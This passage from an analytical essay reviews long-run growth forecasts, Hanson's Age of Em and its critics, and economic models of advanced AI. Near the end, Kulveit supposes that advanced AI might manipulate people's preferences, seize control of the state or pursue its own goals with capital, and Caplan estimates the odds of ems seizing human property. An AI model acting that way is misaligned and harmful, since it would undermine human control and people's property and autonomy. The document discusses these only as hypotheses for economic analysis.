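He did not believe output would become infinite, because ideas take time to spread and the Earth receives only so much energy. He thought the result suggested that the world economy is "intrinsically unstable" and that output might surge, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse. To illustrate a collapse, he added natural resources that production uses up. Simulated output then shot upwards and fell to almost nothing, much as it does in World3. His conclusion is a sensible reading of the mathematics, but it is far weaker than a forecast because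 it covers nearly every dramatic outcome.

### Hanson's eras

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, described the same history without a curve that reaches infinity. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) used De Long's series with different estimates for the earliest dates. It treated world output as a combination of several parts, each growing at its own constant rate, like bank accounts that earn different rates of interest. A large account that earns little interest makes up almost all of the total for a long time, until a tiny one that earns a lot overtakes it.

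He estimated doubling times using a simple sum and a version he preferred, in which successive eras can complement or replace each other.

| Era | Simple sum | Preferred version |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed, from about 1730 | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

In the preferred version, output doubled about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. Hanson also compared hunting with the earlier growth of animal brains and found a factor of about 150. If the next era speeds up by one of these factors, the doubling time will fall from 6.3 years to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. He concluded that the world would probably see a dramatic change within a century, possibly to an economy that doubles every two weeks. In the abstract of the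 final version, Hanson wrote more cautiously that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new era with a doubling time of days. He later wrote a book about what such an era might be like.

Hanson tested his method using only data up to 1900. The simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth. The first result is impressive, but industrial growth was well under way by 1900, so the test shows that the method can extend an era that has begun, not that it can predict a new one.

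In the preferred version, the industrial era's contribution to output overtakes the farming era's in 2020, when the economy's growth rate should be halfway between the rates of the two eras, or more than 5 percent a year. World output actually doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of about 3.7 percent a year.

### Garfinkel's objections

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, who researches the long-run effects of AI, reported that Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from "a single speculative paragraph" in an older book. He concluded that growth clearly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but that there is almost no evidence that this continued a long trend. A one-off change from farming to industry fits the evidence at least as well.

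In Kremer's own table, whether population growth sped up at all between the start of farming and 1500 depends on one uncertain number, the population in AD 1. The table has 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, so yearly growth rises from about 0.037 percent in the first period to 0.061 percent in the second. If the true figure for AD 1 was 255 million, 50 percent higher, growth instead falls from about 0.042 to 0.034 percent. Roodman used a margin of error of 75 percent for that date.

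The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Garfinkel's post, accepted that this removed some evidence for steady acceleration but still thought the smooth curve was the better starting point. It has fewer adjustable numbers, and a model with more of them will usually fit better whether or not it is true. He added that growth since 1500, where the data are best, looks like continuous acceleration, and that a few fixed growth rates fit it badly. Garfinkel replied that a change from farming to industry spread over several centuries would look much the same. Garfinkel is right about that period, because growth rises throughout it in both accounts.

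Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether b equals 1, as in Kremer's model, when any b above zero leads to infinity. Garfinkel's own estimate from population data up to 1700 ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes both steady exponential growth and curves that reach infinity. Replying under the post, Roodman also asked for a precise account of the random errors in each model, without which nobody can say that one fits better than another. He accepted that growth might speed up in separate episodes, but noted that this should do little to reassure anyone who expects stability, since Hanson's episodes also end in a much faster era.

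If growth came in separate episodes, another change of era is possible. But Hanson's series contains only two such changes since humans appeared, which is very little evidence about whether a third is coming.

### Growth since 1960

The world has fallen behind Roodman's curve. With b at 0.55 and t* at 2047, output in 2019 should have been growing by about 6.5 percent a year, almost twice the actual rate. If we keep the same b but start from the actual rate, the curve reaches infinity in about 2069.

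Kremer explained the shortfall by how population growth changes with income. Population grows faster as very poor people become better off, but beyond some level of income people have fewer children. Technology eventually improves faster than population can grow, so incomes rise past that level and population growth slows. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) makes the same defence, arguing that falling birth rates, together with theories in which growth comes from new ideas, explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth of the past 150 years.

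The explanation is plausible, and evidence on birth rates supports it. But Kremer proposed it after population growth had slowed, so the slowdown doesn't count as a successful prediction. The explanation also doesn't fully account for why income growth has been so steady. Roodman points out that American population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing by about 1.7 percent.

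If the defenders are right, the curve also stops being useful as a forecast. It described a world in which more output led to more people and more people led to more ideas, but more output no longer leads to more people. Growth would speed up again only if something else replaced extra people as a source of ideas. Davidson and others think AI could, but that claim needs theory and evidence beyond ten thousand years of population estimates.

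Recent data may not even support exponential growth. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) found that productivity tends to rise by a constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage, so its growth rate gradually falls. A forecaster therefore has three curves to choose from, which imply very different futures. Kuznets faced the same problem with seventy years of American data.

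### Dating the next change

The long record is more useful for comparing accounts of the past. Roodman tested the idea that output grew at one constant average rate throughout history and firmly rejected it. Better archaeology could also help settle whether growth sped up before 1500. Garfinkel collected studies that use radiocarbon dates to estimate ancient populations, and some show separate population surges in different regions around the time farming became intensive. Historians don't yet agree on how far to trust that method, but evidence can inform the debate.

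The predicted date of a future change depends heavily on which years the forecaster uses. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports when output would become infinite according to trends from different periods. The years from about 0 to 500 imply a date between 1700 and 2000, those from 500 to 1000 imply about 2100, and those from 1300 to 1950 imply the late twentieth century.

The predicted date also moves as time passes. When Roodman stopped his series in 2000, the median was 2031, and 19 more years of data moved it to 2047. With De Long's figures up to 2000, the median was 2022. Hanson's estimates for the start of the next era each assume that the industrial era will resemble one of the earlier ones. They ranged from 1963 to 2162, and three had already passed when he published them.

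## The Age of Em: deriving a future economy from one assumed technology

Hanson's growth eras suggest that the world economy could one day grow far faster, but a growth curve can't show what would cause the change. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumed one possible cause, that engineers learn to copy human brains in computers, and used standard economics and other social science to work out the consequences.

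An em, short for brain emulation, is a computer model of a particular person's brain, accurate enough to respond as that person would. It could hold a conversation or do a job, and its owner could copy it as easily as any other file. In Hanson's scenario, most ems live in virtual reality in a few dense cities, work most of the time, and think about a thousand times as fast as we do. He makes hundreds of forecasts about them, covering their wages, marriages, laws and religion.

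In a talk also called *The Age of Em*, Hanson argued that although we have no artifacts from the future, as historians have documents and buildings from the past, we can apply theory drawn from the past to stated assumptions. He assumed that buyers and sellers compete with little regulation, that people have got used to the new technology, and that ems are sealed boxes, which their owners can copy, erase, speed up or slow down but not edit. He compared this to looking for lost keys under the lamppost, because he chose assumptions that let him reach definite conclusions. His forecasts are therefore conditional, and he wanted to describe what would happen if people did little to avoid it.

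### What economists leave out

Hanson had complained for years that nobody did this kind of work. In *The Economics of Science Fiction*, he wrote that economists who look more than a few years ahead almost always ignore specific technologies and assume that the economy will keep working much as it does today. Engineers do think about specific technologies, but they often combine reasonable physics with "laughable economic assumptions". He repeated the complaint in a 2009 book chapter, *The economics of brain emulations*, writing that each group relies on amateur intuitions about the other's subject. Hanson knew both groups, having spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA before his doctorate in social science.

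The complaint is fair for most long-range economic forecasts. The model that Müller and colleagues used to project incomes, for example, contains no technologies. But a forecast that names no inventions can't be wrong about which one arrives. Hanson accepted that risk by assuming a particular technology, which let him say much more about the future.

### From cheap copies to monthly doubling

Hanson's most important forecasts build on one another, starting with engineering. Making an em requires fast, cheap parallel computers, scans that show which cells in a brain connect to which, and a model of how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. Hanson thought all three would probably be good enough within about a century. He told the science journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that engineers need to understand only the individual cell types, since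 they can move software to a new computer without knowing how the software works.

This is an engineering assumption, and economics can't provide evidence for it. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, researchers have built whole-brain models of the fruit fly that reproduce known circuit dynamics, and have run simulations with simplified biology that approach the size of a human brain. But no method has yet recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once in enough detail to catch each signal.

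Cheap copying would drive down wages. Suppose that a skilled lawyer earns $100 an hour and that the hardware to run a copy of her costs $5 an hour. Anyone who runs another copy makes $95 an hour, so people keep adding copies until lawyers are so plentiful that the wage is close to $5. The same happens in every other job ems can do. Economists call such a supply of labour elastic, because a small rise in pay above cost brings in many more workers. Hanson estimated that once about 1,000 people had been scanned, almost all wages would fall to within a factor of four of the cost of the hardware and its utilities.

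This link has the best support, because competition pushes prices towards costs in many markets where new sellers can enter easily. Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University and the book's most persistent critic, accepted it. He wrote on the economics website Econlib that Malthus's theory has failed for biological humans for centuries but "finally comes into its own" once people can copy minds like software. The conclusion still requires that enough ems agree to be copied, that they don't organise to keep wages up, and that governments don't limit copying. Hanson thought that enforcing a limit would require intrusive surveillance of computers worldwide.

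Ordinary people would no longer be able to earn a living. Hanson expected them to become rich as a group, because they would own nearly all the capital at the start. But those who owned little besides their ability to work would starve unless they had already arranged insurance or some way of sharing.

The last link is growth. In a common textbook formula, labour gets two-thirds of income and

output = machines^(1/3) × workers^(2/3)

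If we double the machines but not the workers, output rises by only 26 percent, because there are too few people to use the new machines. If we double both, output doubles. Today's economy can't double its workforce quickly, so it grows mainly by improving its machines. An economy that makes its workers, the ems, in factories can grow as fast as those factories can produce more factories and more ems.

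The formula implies faster growth but doesn't determine how much faster. In the abstract of Hanson's 1998 paper on machine intelligence, growth rates rise "by an order of magnitude or more". If output now doubles every 15 years, growth ten times as fast would double it every year and a half. Hanson's book assumes that output doubles every month, which is 180 times as fast as now.

Hanson had two reasons for choosing a month as the em economy's doubling time. The first was a 3D printer that could print about half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took as long to make, the printer could reproduce itself in about a week, and if they took ten times as long, in about five weeks. The second was the pattern in his growth eras, which rests on two past transitions. Both are guesswork. The printer could not make its own motors and circuits, and the em economy would consist largely of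 computers, whose chips come from factories that now take years to build.

Monthly doubling would also run into physical limits quickly, because output would grow 4,096-fold in a year. The world uses about 20 trillion watts of energy, and the Earth absorbs about 6,000 times as much from the sun. If energy use doubled along with output, it would exceed the sunlight the Earth absorbs within 13 months. Hanson expected ems to run on very efficient hardware, and he thought the era would last only a year or two. But he also expected the em economy to produce mostly computers, energy, cooling and buildings, so its energy use could hardly stay flat.

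### Caplan's objections

Caplan thought the growth forecast was the craziest of the book's many overconfident claims. He allowed a 1 percent chance that ems would appear within a century, but in his reply to Hanson on Econlib (2016) he called one in a million a generous estimate of the chance that they would then make world output double every month. He argued that zoning rules, scarce resources and hostile governments would get in the way, and that faster growth would meet more of these obstacles. He accused Hanson of mechanically applying growth theory to a situation that it "was never designed to handle".

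In *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that someone could have used the same argument to rule out the jumps from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. The obstacles delayed those jumps but didn't prevent them. This is a good answer to Caplan's separate claim that output will never double even once a year. It gives much less support to a doubling time of one month, since past accelerations don't show that growth can get that fast. Caplan's one-in-a-million estimate is no better supported, and relied on what he called common-sense scepticism.

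Caplan also argued that Hanson smuggled a moral position into a work of social science. Hanson said he would set aside whether ems are conscious, but he called them people and described them as the reader's descendants. He answered that other words for ems would have made the book unreadable. Caplan estimated on Econlib that only about 2 percent of the book covers the lives of biological humans. Hanson replied that very little happens to humans in the em era, which Caplan found bizarre because in Hanson's own account humans become fabulously wealthy almost overnight.

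Caplan is right about the emphasis, but his objection doesn't affect the wage forecast. A machine that does a lawyer's work for $5 an hour lowers lawyers' pay whether or not it feels anything. The objection matters more for Hanson's statement that most ems would find their lives worth living, and for predicting how the law would treat ems, since that depends on what humans believe about them.

Hanson and Caplan disagreed most about how ems would behave. Hanson expected most ems to be copies of the few hundred most productive humans. He used studies of productive people today to predict that ems would be smart, hard-working, married and religious. Caplan replied that employers would copy the most docile people they could find. Caplan (2016) clarified that he expected a large majority of ems to be effectively slaves, because most humans, and therefore their laws, would not regard them as human.

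Hanson had two good economic replies to the claim that ems would be slaves. He expected the first scans to destroy the brain, so the first ems would have to be volunteers, and few people would volunteer for slavery. Owning a slave is also profitable only if a free worker earns much more than a slave costs to keep, and em wages would already be close to that cost. Caplan answered that slave owners have another advantage because they can use terror. Stalin's nuclear scientists worked in fear of execution and built the bomb quickly.

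Hanson pointed to a large literature on motivating workers, in which threats of pain help only with routine physical work. But Caplan noted that these studies cover people who are free to quit. Applying them to workers who can't quit is extrapolation, like predicting ice-cream sales at £6 from a test at £2.20. Caplan's single Soviet example is weak evidence too. Hanson then surveyed the research on slavery. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, the economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016) called the survey "a bit too quick" and some of its statements wrong. Any author who borrows conclusions from a dozen fields risks such mistakes.

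### Checking the forecasts against theory

Hanson proposed a way to judge the book without waiting for ems. In *My Questions For Bryan* on Overcoming Bias, he asked critics to accept his premises and score each forecast by how well it matched what simple, widely accepted theories imply. They would then compare his score with the score other social science professors would get on the same task.

Caplan put Hanson at the 20th percentile for accuracy and at least the 99th for the number of forecasts. He said that no standard theory predicts which people would be copied, and that the rest of the analysis depends on this. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages. Caplan did so and judged the claims 80 percent wrong. Hanson reviewed these verdicts in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*. He set aside four that he thought were misreadings or beside the point, and counted 12 disagreements among the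 other 19, or 63 percent. Half of those 12 came from Caplan's view that ems would be like robots. Leaving that view aside, Hanson put the figure at 31 percent.

The exercise was small, and a hostile critic chose the claims, but it did test consistency. Two economists from the same department, starting from the same technology, disagreed about whether most of the conclusions followed. Where they disagreed, standard theory didn't settle the question, and one or both had relied on judgment instead.

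### Cowen and Musgrave

Tyler Cowen, another economist at George Mason, liked the book but did not believe its forecast. In Marginal Revolution's *Do I think Robin Hanson's "Age of Em" actually will happen?* (2016), he gave three reasons. The neuroscientists he knew had never mentioned such a future. People who claim expertise in many fields aren't more likely to be right unless they convince the specialists, and he did not see Hanson convincing them. And market prices, which Hanson trusts as a guide to truth, showed no sign of ems, even for 100-year bonds.

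Hanson replied that Cowen had spent too much time around media pundits if he expected to hear a buzz about "anything big that might happen in the next few centuries". Hanson accepted neuroscientists' authority mainly on how hard it is to scan and model brain cells. This is reasonable, since neuroscientists have no special knowledge of how ems would affect wages. But the scenario depends on scanning and modelling brain cells, so their silence still counts against it.

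The bond prices are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose investors thought there was a 1 percent chance that ems would make a 100-year bond worthless. The price would fall by about 1 percent, too little to distinguish from ordinary price movements. Cowen's argument is strong against anyone who is confident that ems are coming soon, but it does little to rule out a small chance that they are.

The political scientist Paul Musgrave was more favourable. Musgrave (2016), in *Robin Hanson, The Age of Em [Review]* granted that theorising about the future can look like "playing tennis without a net", since all our evidence about human societies comes from the past. But he thought it deserved well above zero effort, and noted that governments and businesses already pay for such work. He found the book's details open to plenty of debate but still thought it showed what social science could contribute.

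### Likely steps and an unlikely whole

Even a reader who finds every step plausible should hesitate over the whole. Suppose cheap ems arrive. For output to double every month, at least five more things have to be true. Enough people must agree to be copied, and governments must not restrict copying. No cheaper kind of AI can take the jobs first. Factories must be able to reproduce nearly everything they are made of within weeks, and energy and materials must not run short. If each of these has an 80 percent chance, given that the ones before it are true, the chance of all five is

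0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 33 percent

If each of five steps has a 90 percent chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is 59 percent. At 60 percent each, it is 8 percent. The steps support one another to some extent, since a government that allows unlimited copying will probably allow fast building too. The later steps therefore deserve a higher chance, but the chances still multiply.

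Caplan used similar arithmetic against Hanson's hope that ems would let humans live in peace as wealthy retirees. If each generation of ems has a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, and a human year contains about a hundred generations, the chance of seizure is about 40 percent a year. At Hanson's typical em speed, a human year would contain about 33 generations of 30 years each, which lowers the chance to about 15 percent. Hanson said he had offered only a reasonable hope and could say little about what would follow the em era.

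Most of the book's forecasts don't depend on one another, though. If ems turn out to be less religious than Hanson expects, his forecast of city sizes is unaffected. If 300 separate forecasts each have a 60 percent chance of being right, we should expect about 180 to be right, although the chance that all of them are is practically zero. Forecasts that share an assumption fail together if it is wrong, as Caplan's check of five pages showed for the assumption that ems are docile.

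Hanson never claimed that the scenario as a whole was likely. He told Horgan that if the future deserves a hundred books, each scenario with at least a 1 percent chance deserves one, and that ems meet that standard. An interviewer at Singularity Weblog reported his estimate as 1 in 1,000, which is a tenth of the minimum his own rule requires for a book.

### The assumption that has aged worst

Hanson assumed that when ems arrive, other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human abilities, which leaves a long period when ems are in demand. He had asked AI researchers with at least 20 years in the field how far it had come in that time. They typically said 5 to 10 percent of the way to human abilities, which implies 200 to 400 years for the whole distance. Bayesian Investor's sympathetic review, *The Age of Em* (2016), counted the related assumption that human-level intelligence is hard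 to understand among the book's most uncertain. AI that doesn't copy a brain has since advanced far faster than the researchers' answers implied, while brain emulation is still at the stage of flies and worms. Human-level AI will probably arrive before ems.

This doesn't make the forecasts false, because they apply only if their condition holds. But it removes most of the reason to care about those that depend on ems being copies of people, such as the forecasts about their marriages, religion and loyalty to other copies of themselves. The forecasts of falling wages and faster growth require only that factories can make a cheap substitute for human workers, and Hanson said in his talk that they apply to any sort of robot. He also proposed a three-year study of what would happen if AI came from a steady accumulation of software instead.

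## Models of an economy with advanced AI

Economists who model AI directly, without copied brains, have reached very different conclusions about the next century. In some of their models growth barely changes for decades, and in others income becomes infinite. Many of these models fit the past about equally well, and their conclusions differ mainly because of one number, the elasticity of substitution.

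### Two economies that look the same today

The elasticity of substitution, which also appears in Nordhaus's reply to the *Limits* team, measures how easily one input to production can replace another. Here the inputs are the tasks that machines do and the tasks that people do. Suppose machine work becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to human work. If the elasticity is 0.5, firms raise the ratio of machine work to human work by about 5 percent, so machine work's share of their spending falls. If the elasticity is 2, they raise the ratio by about 20 percent, and machine work's share rises.

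Suppose the ice-cream seller buys a machine that makes ice cream a hundred times as fast as she can. If customers will buy only from a person, she can sell only as much as she can serve, so most of the machine's capacity goes to waste and the elasticity is low. If customers are happy to serve themselves, she can sell far more of what the machine makes, and the elasticity is high.

To see what this does to a whole economy, let automated and human tasks have equal shares, and let people's productivity stay the same. Call the productivity of the automated tasks A, starting from 1, and the elasticity σ (sigma). The standard formula is

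output = (½ × A^((σ−1)/σ) + ½)^(σ/(σ−1))

| Productivity of automated tasks (A) | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.048 | 1.049 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited |

When A is 1.1, the two economies differ by less than 0.2 percent, which is too little to see in national statistics. When A is 100, the economy with the low elasticity is about twice as rich as it was at the start, and the other is about thirty times as rich. The low-elasticity economy can never do better than double, just as an hour-long job that is half machine time and half human time can never take less than half an hour, however fast the machine gets.

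Spending shares provide better evidence on the elasticity than total output does. When A rises to 1.1, the automated tasks' share of spending falls from 50 to about 48 percent in one economy and rises to about 51 percent in the other. Economists can look for shifts like this in the accounts of firms and industries, and most find an elasticity between capital and labour below 1. But their estimates come from decades in which machines could do only some of the work, so applying them to an economy in which machines can do nearly all of it is extrapolation.

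### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

Daron Acemoglu, one of the economists behind the study of settler deaths, published a well-known low estimate of AI's effects in 2024. He looked only ten years ahead and assumed small changes, for which the elasticity hardly matters. In the table, a 10 percent improvement in half of all tasks raises output by about 5 percent in both economies, because half of 10 is 5. Acemoglu did the same kind of multiplication. He put the tasks that AI would affect at roughly 5 percent of the economy, and the average saving on them at roughly 14 percent:

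0.05 × 0.14 = 0.7 percent over ten years

That adds 0.07 percentage points to annual growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that doesn't come from adding workers and machines.

This result depends mostly on which tasks Acemoglu assumes AI can do. According to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and calculated 0.7 points a year, ten times as much. AI can also do many things now that it could not do in 2024, and Acemoglu's multiplication cannot be used to predict which tasks will join the list. His figure is therefore an estimate of what the AI of 2024 would do. We can learn almost nothing about the distant future from it, and he did not claim that we could.

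Counting tasks one at a time may also be misleading. The Stanford economist Philip Trammell told Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, about a conversation with Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI, who had helped produce the task estimates that Acemoglu used. Mishkin had to email Trammell about the limits of such models and then discuss them with him on a video call. AI might have written the email faster, but she would then have had to learn its wording before the call, so it was quicker to write it herself. Counting tasks would lead us to predict that AI doubles her output, but AI adds nothing until it can also take the call. If many jobs are like this, the gains from AI will come later and more suddenly than task counts suggest.

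### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, both at Stanford, allow for changes of any size, so the elasticity matters a great deal to them. They set it at 0.3. At that value every task is essential, and the task that an economy does worst, its weakest link, holds back everything else. If machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of all spending, then

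output rises by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

With s and σ both at 0.5, this gives the ceiling of 2 in the table. Software makes up about 2 percent of American output, so free and unlimited software would raise output by about 2 percent with an elasticity of 0.5, and by less than 1 percent with 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also consider all work that can be done from a computer at home, which they put at a third of output. Making machines infinitely good at it would raise output by less than a fifth with an elasticity of 0.3 and by half with 0.5, and would more than triple it with 0.75.

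Jones and Tonetti then turned to American data since 1950. No official source records which tasks machines took over each year, so they asked ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call a "heroic measurement". They found that machines had improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people had improved at theirs. If machines had taken over no more tasks after 1950, the private business sector would have lost 87 percent of its TFP growth up to 2023. These results depend heavily on the chatbot's answers. When Jones and Tonetti halved the rate of automation it reported, the lower limit on the machines' advantage fell from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

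Jones and Tonetti built these findings into a model of the future in which machines also take over research, so more automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation. They tried three assumptions about the last few tasks: people always do 3 percent of tasks, machines eventually do everything, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

All three versions match the same history and give almost the same forecast for the next 75 years. Growth rises slowly from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent in 2075, and income in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would be if growth had stayed constant. The forecasts diverge after that. With full automation, income becomes infinite. If some tasks always need people, growth eventually falls towards 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. In the third version, growth keeps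 rising gradually. So in this model, an economist in 2100 with perfect records of the whole century could not tell whether growth was going to explode or slow down.

A second set of simulations assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent a year by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. But these simulations start with growth of 4.2 percent a year, about twice the actual rate.

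Jones and Tonetti's slow acceleration therefore depends on an elasticity that stays well below 1. They have some past evidence for this, including a recent estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for capital and labour. They have no evidence on how many tasks machines will never do, and say they chose the three values to illustrate different possibilities.

The model also assumes that new ideas improve all tasks according to a fixed pattern. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objected that inventors would concentrate on the bottlenecks, where improvements would be most profitable. Coey also doubted that the relation between research spending and new ideas would stay the same once AI was doing the research. This is the Lucas critique applied to technology, and it is a serious objection to any model estimated on data from before modern AI. Coey admitted, though, that suggesting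 extensions is much easier than building them.

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads across tasks fast enough. Benjamin Jones, by contrast, argues that physical experiments, regulators and slow adopters would cause delays even if intelligence were unlimited, as Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek report in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*. Each of these models is a valid conditional forecast, and economists disagree about which conditions will hold.

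Weak links may delay the benefits of AI without delaying the dangers. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that if a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, someone who uses AI to break a single link, such as the financial system, can do enormous harm.

### Inequality in the 22nd century

Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel assume that the weak links will disappear. Their December 2025 essay, *Capital in the 22nd Century*, starts from the work of the French economist Thomas Piketty. He argued in 2013 that inequality tends to keep growing unless wars or taxes interrupt it, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns on their savings.

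Many economists objected that capital needs workers. A third hammer is not much use to someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulate capital, its return falls and wages rise. Trammell and Patel agree that this happened in the past, and cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. But they argue that robots and AI will not need workers, so each new machine will stay useful however many others there are. Capital's share of income, which has been between 20 and 40 percent in rich countries, will then rise towards 100 percent.

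Income inequality would then come to resemble wealth inequality, which is much greater. Economists measure both with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before taxes and benefits, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares in companies. The highest national income Gini on record is South Africa's 0.63 in 2014. Trammell and Patel think the income Gini could settle at about 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return.

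Trammell and Patel expect inequality to grow further, because the rich probably won't save and earn at the same rates as everyone else. If one family's fortune grows by 10 percent a year and another's by 8 percent, the ratio between them grows more than sixfold in a century. Today a rich family's heirs often lose their position to people who earn high wages or start companies, but nobody could rise that way if machines did all the work. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, combining imported machines with cheap labour. Trammell and Patel conclude that a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality becoming extreme.

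Everything here depends on full automation. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel define this as machines being able to make every good and service, or a close substitute, and capital being abundant. In the table, the economy moves from the column for 0.5 to the column for 2. They argue that this will happen because, if anyone can build a machine that replaces a worker at some price, doing so will eventually be profitable as long as wages keep rising. That is a good argument if such machines are possible for every kind of work. They make no claim about when.

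### Albrecht's reply

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI may make machines a much better substitute for workers and that capital's share of income may rise a lot. But he denies that workers' share must therefore fall to zero. That would happen only if people had no advantage at anything or capital grew without limit.

Capital keeps growing only while saving pays. The return has to cover the loss in value of the machines and reward savers for waiting. If machines lose 5 percent of their value each year and savers want 3 percent for waiting, the next machine has to earn 8 percent a year. Rapid progress raises the required return by making machines obsolete sooner. If this year's AI chips lose 30 percent of their value because next year's are better, the next chip has to earn 33 percent. Accumulation stops if the return ever falls below that, however many machines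 there already are. Capital's share of income might then be 70 or 80 percent, with the rest going to workers.

Albrecht is right that Trammell and Patel's conclusion needs returns to stay high forever, and that easy substitution alone doesn't guarantee that they will. His point about obsolescence is weaker. Chips lose value quickly because next year's chips do more for the same money, which also raises the return on new investment. He acknowledges that these two effects work against each other, and nobody knows which will be stronger in a century. The worry would also remain if capital's share of income stopped at 80 percent, since that is still double the largest share capital has normally taken.

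His objection to the tax is stronger for the years when production still needs workers. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, a tax makes them save less. Firms then have fewer machines, and wages fall. Trammell and Patel agree that the tax would slow growth, but think its benefits outweigh this.

### What economists expect

Economists can also ask their colleagues which of these futures they expect. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working on AI at companies and research institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate prediction, and 401 members of the American public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and asked about the American economy in 2030 and 2050. Those dates are much less than a century away, but the survey is good evidence on why experts disagree.

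The survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI does half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, can run a company and can control robots in any home or factory. On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance, and the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined 61 percent chance.

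The median forecast in every group, taking all the possibilities together, was growth of 2.5 percent a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2 percent in the medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run. Assuming rapid progress, the median economist forecast growth of 3.5 percent, which would make the economy of 2050 about 25 percent larger than growth of 2.5 percent would. In the May 2026 version of the study, the figure for experts in general is around 4 percent.

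Assuming rapid progress, the economists also expected the share of adults who work or are looking for work to fall from about 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050, and the richest tenth of households to own 80 percent of the country's wealth. They were very uncertain about growth, with an 80 percent range for 2050 of 1 to 7 percent a year. A century of growth at those rates would multiply output by 2.7 at the low end and by almost 870 at the high end.

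Each person gave forecasts for every scenario and estimated how likely it was. Karger and colleagues could therefore separate disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about how it would affect the economy. They found that experts' long-run forecasts differ mainly because experts disagree about the economic effects. Forecasts also varied more within groups than between them, so the disagreement is not simply between economists and technologists.

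This finding fits the models well. Two economists can agree that machines will soon be a hundred times as productive, yet one may expect output to double and the other expect it to rise thirtyfold. The finding also means that better evidence on AI's abilities, which arrives every month, won't settle most of the disagreement.

The forecasts deserve less weight. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, several economists doubted that double-digit growth could last in a rich country because it never has. That is a sensible starting point, but it assumes that the future will resemble the past, and the models disagree about whether it will. At least the forecasts for 2030 can soon be checked to see which group best understood the early effects.

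### What the models take for granted

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argued in 2026 that the trouble lies in assumptions economists don't notice they are making. An economic model reduces the world to perhaps ten numbers and a few equations. Kulveit thinks the mathematics is usually right and nearly all the difficulty is in choosing what to leave out. He criticized both Acemoglu's paper and Trammell and Patel's essay, which reach very different conclusions, because both rely on simplifications that suit an economy run by humans.

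One assumption in these models is that people's preferences are stable. Parents can change what a five-year-old wants, sometimes by force or trickery but often just by explaining things, and AI that is far more capable than adults might change what adults want in the same ways. Another assumption is that property is secure. Ownership is often little more than a database entry that a state is able and willing to enforce, and an advanced AI could change who controls the state.

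Kulveit also questioned the distinction between capital and labour. Capital is something people own and can multiply, while labour is something people do. People can own and copy AI as they would a machine, but it can also learn, make decisions and invent things, as a worker can. AI systems might also own capital and spend money on their own goals, although most models assume that all consumers are human.

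His best example concerns comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Economists sometimes use it to argue that people will always have work, since a brilliant lawyer still hires a typist because her time is scarce. But an AI's time isn't scarce if its owner can start another copy, so the typist's wages fall as workers' wages do in Hanson's book.

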